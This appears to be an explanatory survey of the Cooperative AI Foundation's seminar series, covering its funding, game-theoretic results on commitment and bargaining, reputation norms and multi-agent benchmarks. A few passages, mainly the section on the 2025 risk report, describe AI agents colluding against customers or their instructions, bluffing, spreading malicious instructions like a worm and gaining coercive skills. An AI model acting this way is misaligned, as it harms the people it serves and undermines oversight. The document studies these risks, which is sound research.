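# The Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series: speakers, findings and research agenda

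## The foundation, its agenda and how the seminars are organised

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. This field, cooperative AI, aims to make AI systems better at finding and keeping arrangements that benefit everyone involved. CAIF also hosts online seminars where researchers present such work, and it listed 22 of them between January 2022 and November 2026.

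Allan Dafoe and colleagues announced the new charity in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. According to the foundation's early website, it started with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. That funder has since changed its name twice, so the same funding is listed under three names. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, used Polaris Ventures in an older version of its entry on the foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, the name the foundation now uses, in the March 2025 version. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, sits on the foundation's board of trustees.

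The foundation's stated mission is to fund work that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of everyone. Cooperative intelligence means the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, though the foundation concedes that nobody has fully defined those skills yet. David Norman and Lewis Hammond, the foundation's managing director and research director, describe two strands of this work in its *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025). The first is avoiding the harm that can come from many AI agents interacting, such as automated transactions setting off a bank run. The second is building AI that helps people cooperate, such as tools that let a very large population deliberate and reach a decision.

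The wording has shifted a little over time. In its *Chief Executive Officer* (2026) job notice, the foundation wrote that it wanted to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate". Control is a more guarded aim than improvement, and for good reason, since AI systems that cooperate too well with each other may work against the people they serve. The foundation also conceded in the notice that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than its founders had expected, and that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might need to change. Brigit Goebelbecker, previously at the UK AI Security Institute, became its first chief executive in October 2026 (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

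### Social dilemmas and the basic terms

Most of the seminars concern some version of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act that way. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

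If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting earns 1 more whatever *p* is, so a better guess about the other player doesn't change which choice is better. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium can therefore leave every player worse off than another outcome would.

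One way out is to change the payoffs. If both players bind themselves in advance to pay a fine of 2 for defecting, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. A player who defects against a defector gets −1, less than the 0 from cooperating. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Such a binding and believable promise or threat is called a commitment, and AI agents may have new ways of making one.

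The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Mixed-motive settings differ from chess, where the players' interests are opposed, and from two people carrying a table, where their interests agree. Bargaining is mixed-motive too, and often has many equilibria. For example, two companies may both profit from a common technical standard while each prefers its own. Either standard would be stable, so the companies can't choose between them on stability alone.

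Much of the research on artificial agents uses reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. If the reward is the agent's own payoff in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, training pushes it towards defection, as the arithmetic above shows. Newer studies look at language-model agents, which are large language models set up to take actions as well as answer questions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without step-by-step reasoning, even though they have learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and trust. According to the abstract in the foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, began the first seminar with the concern that AI systems that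 each stubbornly pursue their own objectives may all end up far worse off than they needed to be.

### What the foundation pays for

The foundation weighs possible projects by their importance, tractability and neglectedness (whether someone else would do the work anyway). It also favours "differential progress", which means prioritising skills that reliably help everyone over dual-use skills that can equally serve deception or coercion. Clifton and Sammy Martin defended this distinction in the seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022).

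The guidelines for *Research Grants 2025* (2025) list the foundation's top priorities for that year as understanding and evaluating the cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities of AI systems. The foundation generally excluded work on aligning one AI with one human. It also distinguished "AI for cooperation", which it funds, from "cooperation for AI", which means helping the people building AI to work together. It was much less interested in settings where all agents share a goal, because it thinks the most important failures happen when agents' objectives differ. It gave coordination between self-driving cars as an example of an application too narrow to interest it much. Its grants up to then had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

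In June 2026 the sums grew. With Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research funder ARIA, the foundation opened a fund of up to $10 million, which it described in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Single awards could reach $1 million, twice the foundation's earlier grant of $500,000 to set up Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The target was large populations of agents that different companies and people deploy on shared infrastructure, in contrast to the more common present-day case of one operator running a team. Applicants could propose:

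- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- research on how networks of agents gain collective capabilities, fail or become volatile;
- stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents would rely on when dealing with strangers;
- methods for monitoring deployed populations and limiting the harm they do.

All four areas belong to the strand about preventing harm. The call included nothing on tools that help people cooperate, although a fair amount of the seminar series has covered that strand.

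### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the harm-prevention strand. The foundation published this technical report, which has 44 authors, in February 2025. It is a convenient yardstick for the series because it sorts the problems by what goes wrong and why. The foundation's *New Report* announcement summarises both lists.

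There are three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate even though they share a goal, as when two vehicles trying to avoid a crash swerve to the same side. In conflict, they fail because their goals differ, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others or against their instructions. For example, pricing agents for rival shops would be colluding against customers if they learned to keep prices high.

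The seven risk factors are conditions under which such failures become more likely:

- Information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another does not. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent that both hide their limits can miss a deal that suits both.
- Network effects, where a small change in the connections between agents causes a large change in the behaviour of the whole. A rumour that would have died in one group can spread widely after a single new link joins that group to others.
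- Selection pressures, where competition and repeated retraining favour bad behaviour. If customers keep whichever negotiating agent gets the lowest price, agents that bluff may crowd out honest ones.
- Destabilising dynamics, where agents adapt to each other and feed a spiral. Trading programs that sell because others are selling can turn a dip into a crash.
- Commitment and trust, which can fail in two directions: agents that cannot trust each other lose mutual gains, and agents that can bind themselves may use the ability to threaten. The slides for Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, open with one self-driving car trying to bully another out of its lane by threatening to tailgate it.
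- Emergent agency, where a group has goals or capabilities that its members lack. Norman and Hammond's Athens article has the case of several agents that each take a harmless-looking step and together create a biological threat.
- Multi-agent security, meaning weaknesses that exist only because agents are connected. A malicious instruction could pass from one agent to the next much as a computer worm does.

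The categories overlap. Conitzer's tailgating car, for instance, is a case of conflict that depends on both commitment and private information, since neither car knows what the other's passenger would do. The lists do not rank the risks by likelihood. When the report came out, the foundation wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. It called for technical work on prevention, help from other disciplines, and new ways of testing AI systems together, since developers were testing them in isolation.

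The report is a limited measure of the seminars. It covers little of the strand about helping people cooperate, so a talk on AI and democratic deliberation could score badly against it and still serve the foundation's mission well. It also gives miscoordination as much prominence as conflict, whereas the grant guidelines of the same year rank problems with shared goals much lower. The report is not independent of the seminars either. Six of the seven talks in 2022 had a speaker who later became an author of the report, so some overlap was almost certain.

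Hammond was already presenting this material in December 2023, when he told a workshop audience who had come for solutions that he had brought "a big list of risks" instead (Hammond, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2023). The seminar on the finished report took place on 26 June 2025. The foundation's page for the seminar, *Exploring Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), said it would cover where these risks sit within AI safety and governance, what drives them, how the failures come about, and what might reduce them.

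It is unclear exactly who spoke that day. The foundation's index lists only Hammond. The event description names Hammond, Gillian Hadfield and Jakob Foerster, but the speaker list on the same page names Hadfield and Michael Dennis. All four co-wrote the report.

### The three runs

The June 2025 event opened the second of three runs. The first, "New Directions in Cooperative AI", had seven talks between January and May 2022. The foundation wanted them to be "explicitly agenda-setting", with each speaker describing a line of work that many researchers could take up and the foundation could support.

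Applicants submitted proposals of up to two pages. The foundation asked them what researchers know and still need to know in order to build cooperative AI, what research agenda they proposed, whether its insights would still hold as AI became more powerful, and what practical steps the foundation could take. It also asked why the proposal might not deserve priority, and whether there was any way to find out. Successful applicants received $5,000 for the extra work. Each talk had two discussants, and the last four talks ran for ninety minutes instead of an hour. The gaps between talks varied from six days to six weeks, although the foundation advertised the series as fortnightly.

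The abstracts from 2022 argue for what researchers ought to do. Edward Hughes of DeepMind, in *Cultural Evolution as a Cooperative AI Generating Algorithm* (2022), called his proposed path "important, tractable and under-explored", which matches the foundation's three criteria almost word for word. Wolfram Barfuss, in *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (2022), explicitly announced a research agenda. These arguments should be judged by whether later work supported them.

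The seminars then stopped for three years. "Updates in Cooperative AI", which began in June 2025, is closer to an ordinary academic seminar, and most of its speakers present results. Raphael Köster of Google DeepMind, for example, used *Modelling Humans with Neural Networks for Behavioural Mechanism Design* (2025) to show what an AI system had learned about sharing a common resource among people. "Fellows' Spotlight" followed in March 2026 and is only for doctoral students the foundation funds. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports that the foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants.

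The foundation currently runs two series side by side, "Updates" and "Fellows' Spotlight". In 2026 the "Updates" speakers have included Tan Zhi Xuan in January (abstract in the foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, 2026), Sahar Abdelnabi in April with *Colosseum* (2026), Michiel Bakker in June with *Closing the Democratic Loop* (2026) and Fernando Santos in July with *Cooperation Through Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The "Fellows' Spotlight" speakers were Nathaniel Sauerberg with *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Claude Formanek with *Benchmarking Offline RL in Mixed-Motive Social Settings* (2026) and Niklas Lauffer with *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2026). The foundation's numbering is unreliable. It introduced both Bakker's and Santos's talks as the ninth "Updates" seminar, though Santos's was the tenth. It also introduced both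 Sauerberg's and Formanek's as the first "Fellows' Spotlight".

| Date | Speaker in the index | Title | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan 2022 | Vincent Conitzer | AI Agents May Cooperate Better if They Don't Resemble Us | New Directions |
| 17 Feb 2022 | Joel Leibo | How to Measure and Train the Social-Cognitive Capacities, Representations, and Motivations Underlying Cooperation | New Directions |
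| 10 Mar 2022 | Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin | Differential Progress in Cooperative AI | New Directions |
| 22 Apr 2022 | Edward Hughes | Cultural Evolution as a Cooperative AI Generating Algorithm | New Directions |
| 28 Apr 2022 | Dorsa Sadigh | What Makes Human Data Special? | New Directions |
| 6 May 2022 | Gillian Hadfield | The Foundations of Cooperative Intelligence | New Directions |
| 19 May 2022 | Wolfram Barfuss | Collective Cooperative Intelligence | New Directions |
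| 26 Jun 2025 | Lewis Hammond | Exploring Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI | Updates |
| 7 Aug 2025 | Raphael Köster | Modelling Humans with Neural Networks for Behavioural Mechanism Design | Updates |
| 11 Sep 2025 | Zhijing Jin | Do LLM Agents Cooperate? | Updates |
| 23 Oct 2025 | Max Kleiman-Weiner | Evolving General Cooperation with a Bayesian Theory of Mind | Updates |
| 20 Nov 2025 | Manon Revel | AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will | Updates |
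| 18 Dec 2025 | Haifeng Xu | The Interplay of Economic Thinking and Language Models | Updates |
| 22 Jan 2026 | Tan Zhi Xuan | Scaling Rational Cooperative Intelligence for Pluralistic AI Futures | Updates |
| 26 Mar 2026 | Nathaniel Sauerberg | Safe Pareto Improvements | Fellows' Spotlight |
| 23 Apr 2026 | Sahar Abdelnabi | Colosseum | Updates |
| 21 May 2026 | Claude Formanek | Benchmarking Offline RL in Mixed-Motive Social Settings | Fellows' Spotlight |
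| 16 Jun 2026 | Michiel Bakker | Closing the Democratic Loop | Updates |
| 25 Jun 2026 | Niklas Lauffer | Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient | Fellows' Spotlight |
| 29 Jul 2026 | Fernando Santos | Cooperation Through Reputation in Multi-Agent Systems | Updates |
| 10 Sep 2026 | Lewis Hammond, Elham Tabassi, Marta Bieńkiewicz | When AI Agents Meet | none given |
| 5 Nov 2026 | Chandler Smith, Qi Guo | Inter-Agent Influence | none given |

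The last two events have no run name. The September event was a panel on governance, and Hammond is the only speaker listed both in the index and on the event's own page, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). On 5 December 2026, the foundation's home page showed nothing later than the November talk.

At least eleven of the 22 events had a speaker who was then, or later became, a trustee, adviser, employee or fellow of the foundation. This is unsurprising in a small field with one specialist funder, but it makes the programme a poor guide to what outsiders think of the foundation's agenda.

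The foundation says it uploads past seminars to its YouTube channel. Its pages link to recordings of four talks: Conitzer's and Leibo's from 2022, Köster's, and Xu's *The Interplay of Economic Thinking and Language Models* (2025). For most of the others, the public record of what the speaker argued consists of an abstract written to advertise the event and any papers the talk was based on.

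## Mathematical arguments about commitment, bargaining and reputation

Vincent Conitzer opened the series in January 2022 by arguing that AI agents can cooperate in ways that people cannot. Designers usually model agents on people, so, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract for the talk, they often overlook very different designs that could escape the familiar social dilemmas. With such designs, many of researchers' intuitions about how to make decisions, and even how to form beliefs, no longer hold.

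A slide deck with the talk's title, possibly from a later version, describes a game about quality. Two agents each provide part of a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The service is only as good as its worse part. In Conitzer's table, each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 22 if its own part is the worse one, or 11 if the two parts are equal. Two agents at quality 100 get 111 each. If one drops to 90, it gets 112 and its partner gets 90. The partner's best reply is to drop to 80 and get 102, since matching the 90 would give it 101. Undercutting an equal partner by one step gains 1 at every level above 0, so quality falls until both agents are at 0 and get 11 each. An agent that raises its quality alone from there gets nothing.

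Both agents care mostly about the quality of the service, which is also what their users want. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that a finer quality scale can bring the agents' goals as close to the users' as one likes, but the only equilibrium is still the worst quality. Common learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own payoff would also reach that equilibrium. So getting each agent's goals almost right does not guarantee a good result when the agents interact.

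People escape such traps mostly through repeated interaction. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, which deters defection by anyone who cares enough about later rounds. But some games happen only once (Conitzer and Oesterheld's example is nuclear war), and cooperation sustained by repetition can be brittle. Catherine Moon and Conitzer modelled players on social networks, where news of a defection takes time to spread. They found that a gradual change in the parameters could move the whole network abruptly from complete cooperation to none.

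### Agents that can read each other's code

An opponent may be able to read exactly how a program will decide, which is impossible with a person. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code matches its own and defects otherwise.

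If both players submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by one character, the other player's program defects and the deviating player gets at most 1. So neither player can gain by deviating, even though the game has only one round.

The need for identical code makes this approach fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund gets 2 units of value from every dollar either fund spends fighting global warming, and 3 from every dollar it spends cleaning its own town's streets. Each gets 40,000 units if both fight global warming and 30,000 if both clean streets. But a fund that cleans streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000, so both clean streets. Matching programs would solve the problem, but funds with different causes would probably run different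 software.

Caspar Oesterheld, a frequent co-author of Conitzer's, proposed a sturdier program that doesn't require the two programs to match. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends because each level has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating further. Each level above then copies that cooperation. A player who always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 3 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.02 on average, while a player who cooperates gets 2.

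Conitzer's slides also show a gradual route to cooperation, in which the players take turns publishing lines of code. Red's first line makes Red cooperate with probability 40%, and Blue is supposed to answer with a similar line. If Blue refuses, Red defects the other 60% of the time, and Blue gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it would get from full cooperation.

The possibility of simulation can also encourage cooperation. In the trust game, one player can send another $10, which is tripled to $30, and the recipient may send some of it back. A selfish recipient would keep everything, so a cautious sender sends nothing. But a recipient that thinks it might be a simulation run by the sender as a test has a reason to be generous, because returning money in the test leads the sender to send real money later. How generous it should be depends on how likely it is to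 be a simulation, and philosophers still disagree about how to calculate that probability.

These results assume that each side can inspect or run the program it faces, and that the same program will then act. Today's AI agents seldom meet either condition. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, and reading the weights would not reveal what a model will do. Oesterheld's program only has to run its opponent, which is more realistic for models with public weights, but it would still need the opponent's instructions, memory and tools, and proof that the opponent's owner had not replaced it with a different program. The theory also assumes that a rational designer chooses the program. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms learned to defect when researchers had them play program games.

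### Bargaining without agreeing on what is fair

A deal to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is clearly an improvement, since everyone expects mutual defection without it. But in many bargaining problems, nobody knows what would happen without a deal. Nathaniel Sauerberg's March 2026 talk started from this difficulty. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract, players may disagree about the likely outcome or hide their true beliefs to gain an advantage.

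A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that, however the players would have played the original game, nobody ends up worse off and somebody may end up better off. The players don't have to agree first on which bargain is fair.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other side does, so by default both representatives have one, and if both demand the desert, there is a ruinous war.

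The countries can do better by instead telling their representatives not to involve the army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war.

| Representatives' choices | Payoffs by default, and in the new instructions | What the countries actually get under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
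| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should bargain just as hard. But if they clash, the countries get 1 each instead of −5. The other outcomes are unchanged. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one. Otherwise, its representative demands the desert with an army. Without that condition, a country that secretly kept its army could get 5 and leave the other with −5.

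The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or the scale of their payoffs. Language models may meet the first assumption in simple games, since *CoopEval* found that recent ones consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, where cooperating is the worse option. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a model trained on many texts about war may well treat an army and an unarmed delegation differently even if the payoffs are identical.

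Each country must also be able to check that the other's representative is pursuing the altered payoffs. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue that this requires a degree of transparency that is often unattainable. They study promises that outsiders can check afterwards from the players' actions. The simplest is a promise not to use certain options. In their example, Alice promises not to put loopholes in a contract, so Bob no longer has to insist on an inflexible one, and every payoff that was possible before rises by 1 for both.

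Their other main method is a token game. The players first promise to act in the real dispute according to the game's result, then write down moves that mean nothing in themselves. In a dispute over a sea passage, a clash of navies gives each country −10, joint control gives each 2, and if only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the token version, a payoff of *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so each country gets −4 from a clash and 3.2 from joint control, and if only one sends its navy, it still gets 5 and the other gets 2. The countries produce these averages with lotteries over real outcomes. For example, a coin toss between joint control and a clash gives an average of −4. Nobody has to see how anyone else makes decisions, and the players can take part themselves. A reasonably fast calculation can determine whether a game has an improvement of this kind, while for promises not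 to use certain options the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

Sauerberg's talk also covered ongoing work on making such improvements possible in more games. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) also lets players destroy some of their own payoff, pay the other player, and trade with an outsider. Trading with an outsider works even in a version of Chicken where every outcome except the crash already has the highest possible total, 6, and the crash gives each player −9. The players promise that if their tokens indicate a crash, they will choose a harmless outcome instead and together pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security, which leaves each of them at −9 as before. They then sell the security and split the price. An outsider who thinks each player will dare with probability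 1/6 should pay up to 24 × 1/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The players keep that money whatever happens, and the incentives in the game stay the same.

The comparison used 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine options per player. Token games combined with payments helped more often, and by more, than the earlier methods. Random payoffs may not resemble those in real disputes, though, and the payments in the model have no fees or limits.

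Players may still have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. In the same experiments, allowing payments tended to make this second bargain harder, because players could then fight over how to share the gains. Players may also not want to join an improvement that would benefit everyone. If war becomes harmless, for example, a country may demand more. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) proved that under mild assumptions about players' beliefs, each would choose a program that can renegotiate bad outcomes. But in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni concedes that the result requires agents to verify how their opponents would have responded to other commitments. In DiGiovanni's experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, even with plenty of explanation.

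### Skills that also serve deception and coercion

The bargain between Aliceland and Bobbesia depends on a threat to send in the army. In March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin had raised the general problem that skills useful for cooperation can also cause harm. An agent that understands others well can deceive and manipulate them more easily, and an agent that can commit to a peace agreement can also commit to a threat. They therefore argued for differential progress, which means favoring skills that reliably help everyone.

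Commitments can cause harm even when no one intends to coerce. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done, so the demands can't both be met. Safe Pareto improvements look better by Clifton and Martin's standard, because they can make conflict less harmful without giving either side more bargaining power.

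To apply the standard, a funder has to measure it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract mentioned only "early-stage work" on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence, and named no metric. An early version of the foundation's website, which refers readers to the seminar, came closer to a test by defining a cooperative capability as one that increases social welfare "in a wide range of environments". One could give an agent a skill, have the agent play many games with many partners, and see whether total welfare rises. The result would depend heavily on the choice of games. The ability to commit helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be disastrous in Chicken if both drivers commit to going straight.

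The seminar influenced the foundation's funding. Differential progress became one of the foundation's stated principles, and its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites rigorous arguments about whether such capabilities are desirable at all. The foundation also gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor for work in 2025 and 2026 to develop measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities, partly because some of these capabilities are also essential for cooperation. But there is no agreed measure of differential progress yet, so applying the principle still depends on the judgement of whoever awards the grants. The principle may also have a limited effect on whether these skills are developed, since AI companies have commercial reasons to build agents that understand people and negotiate well.

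### Cooperation under the risk of collapse

In his May 2022 talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, Wolfram Barfuss discussed players whose choices change their environment. His slides describe an environment with two states. In the prosperous state, two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 2. Defection can tip the environment into a degraded state, where both players get the same negative payoff whatever they do, until the environment recovers by chance.

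For illustration, suppose that a lone defection has a 10% chance of causing a permanent collapse, and that each player gets −4 per round in the degraded state instead of 1. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1, so all later rounds have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ). Defecting once against a cooperator gains 2 now but loses an expected 0.1 × 5 × γ/(1 − γ) later. Cooperating is better if that loss is more than 2, which happens when γ is above 0.8.

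Barfuss divides the possibilities into three regions. In "tragedy", players do better by defecting. In "coordination", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so players can get stuck in the worse one. In "comedy", cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. If players care enough about the future, they can move from tragedy to comedy without punishment or reputation, because the collapse itself deters defection. Barfuss and Mann later found that players who cannot see the state of the environment clearly may shift abruptly towards cooperation.

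The mathematics describes idealised learners that adapt as if they had a perfect model of their current environment. Real learning algorithms work from limited and noisy experience, and may rarely see a collapse before they cause one. The mathematics also assumes that a collapse harms the agents themselves. A trading agent whose developer rewards it for each day's profit has little reason to care about a market crash next year.

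Barfuss had proposed a research agenda that would combine this kind of mathematics with machine learning, and other seminar speakers took it up. Barfuss, Jessica Flack and colleagues (2025), including Lewis Hammond, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, published *Collective Cooperative Intelligence* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Flack had been a discussant at the talk.

### Reputation and who assigns it

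People often help strangers who will never be able to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity explains this by the good reputation that helpers gain, which makes others more willing to help them. Fernando Santos, who spoke in July 2026, presented three models of it. The first uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. In the second, agents from different groups learn by trial and error, and may learn to reciprocate only within their own group. In the third, language models assign the reputations.

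In the basic game, a donor can give something up to provide someone else with a larger benefit. Observers then rate the donor as good or bad. Under all the well-known norms, helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. The norms differ on how to rate a donor who meets someone rated bad. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues, including Santos, calculated how much cooperation each norm produces in a population of 100. They assumed that the benefit is five times what the donor gives up, that errors occasionally occur, and that everyone agrees on each person's reputation.

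| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Level of cooperation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Under stern judging, people can refuse to help defectors without harming their own reputation. Under image scoring, reputation depends only on the donor's action, so anyone who refuses to help a defector also gets a bad reputation. Under shunning, just meeting someone with a bad reputation gives a person one too, so bad reputations spread.

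Pires and colleagues then asked 21 language models to rate donors in 43,200 short scenarios, which varied the names, the kind of help and the setting. All the models except Llama 2 7B broadly agreed about how to treat good people, but they differed widely about bad people. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, some leaned towards shunning, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule. Nearly all the models' ratings also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and even more with the context of the interaction.

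These differences affect how much cooperation emerges in the evolutionary model. GPT-4o's norm looked close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who had refused to help a good person, and this was enough to keep cooperation low. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation when reputations were shared and almost none when each observer kept a private opinion. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced a moderate amount, but cooperation fell less when opinions were private. When the researchers told some of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, those models all moved towards image scoring, which is far from the best norm if reputations are shared.

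The individual ratings are probably out of date, because newer models have replaced the ones in the study and norms differed considerably even between versions of the same model family. The simulations also assume that the whole population uses one fixed norm and that every bystander sees each interaction. A marketplace with one central rating system might come fairly close to these conditions. But if people's agents run on different models and keep their own records, their opinions will often conflict, and stern judging could then be the worst norm to choose.

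## Tests of artificial agents in simulated dilemmas

Joel Leibo of DeepMind argued in February 2022 that researchers should reverse engineer human cooperation, by working out what lets people cooperate and building that into AI systems. AI researchers often take this approach to perception, attention and memory. According to the abstract in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *How to Measure and Train the Social-Cognitive Capacities, Representations, and Motivations* (2022), Leibo wanted to extend it to social abilities. This requires a way to measure an artificial agent's social abilities, and Leibo proposed using Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind.

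### Trained agents and unfamiliar partners

An agent trained by reinforcement learning often practises with the same partners throughout, and may pick up habits that work only with them. If its partners always cooperate, for example, it never learns how to handle a defector. Melting Pot therefore tests agents with partners they have never met. A population of agents first trains in a game with fixed rules, called a substrate. Researchers then place some of those agents in scenarios that use the same substrate but include unfamiliar agents. Because the agents already know the rules, a drop in performance suggests that they have trouble with the new partners. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the name compares this mixing of two populations to immigration from many cultures into one place.

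At the time of Leibo's talk, Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios. Its designers also used reinforcement learning to produce the unfamiliar agents, which saved labour and lets the tests improve as learning methods do. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) says that the scenarios seem to require an understanding of trust, generosity and forgiveness, but also of stubbornness and deception. So a high score doesn't prove that an agent is good for its partners, since it may reflect the dual-use skills that worried Clifton and Martin.

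Agents in Melting Pot can practise for as long as their designers can run the simulation. Claude Formanek's May 2026 talk was about offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recordings of earlier play. This is useful where trial and error with real people would be too slow or risky. But recordings are a poor guide to other people, because they show only how a partner responded to what somebody did, not how that partner would have responded to something else.

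Formanek's benchmark, *Molten Pot*, has about a terabyte of recorded play from 47 scenarios on five Melting Pot substrates. It tests agents at three levels of social complexity:

- The agent learns from recordings of one scenario and then plays that scenario, with the same kinds of partner.
- The agent learns from all of a substrate's scenarios at once, and must cope with varied partners without any information about which kind it has met.
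- The agent faces social conditions that are missing from its recordings, such as a different role, or partners that demand more cooperation before they return it.

Formanek tested four representative algorithms. They could earn high rewards but often failed when the social conditions changed, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's abstract calls a "social robustness gap". A company that trained a negotiating agent on its own past deals could have the same problem, because the agent might do well on old data but fail with a new kind of counterpart. Language models have learned about people from many other sources, so their gap may be larger or smaller.

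Training an agent with an adversary that looks for its weaknesses can prepare it for unfamiliar partners. This works in games like chess, but if both agents share a reward, the adversary can succeed by sabotaging the task, which teaches its partner nothing. Niklas Lauffer's rational policy gradient, presented in June 2026, restricts the adversary to behaviour that would be the best reply to some possible partner. In a small example from Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), an unrestricted adversary chooses a move that gives its partner a reward of −1 whatever the partner does. A restricted adversary has to expose a weakness that the partner can fix, and the partner learns to mix two moves, for an average reward of at least 0.5 with any rational player. The method prevented sabotage and outperformed existing methods in several popular cooperative games.

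### An agent that looks for others like itself

Max Kleiman-Weiner, who spoke in October 2025, wanted an agent that could cooperate in games it had never seen. The classic strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are simple rules, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. These rules don't apply to a game with five options or three players. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a set of preferences and a way of learning about others.

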